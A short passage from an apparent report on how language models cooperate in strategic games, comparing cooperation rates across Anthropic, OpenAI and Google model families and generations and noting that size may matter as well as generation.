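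Such an account may not carry over to the developer's next model. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found consistent styles of play within model families, and Affonso's four larger Anthropic models cooperated at nearly the same rate, between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent. But cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano under the same payoffs, while among Google's it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, so the change may depend on size as well as generation.
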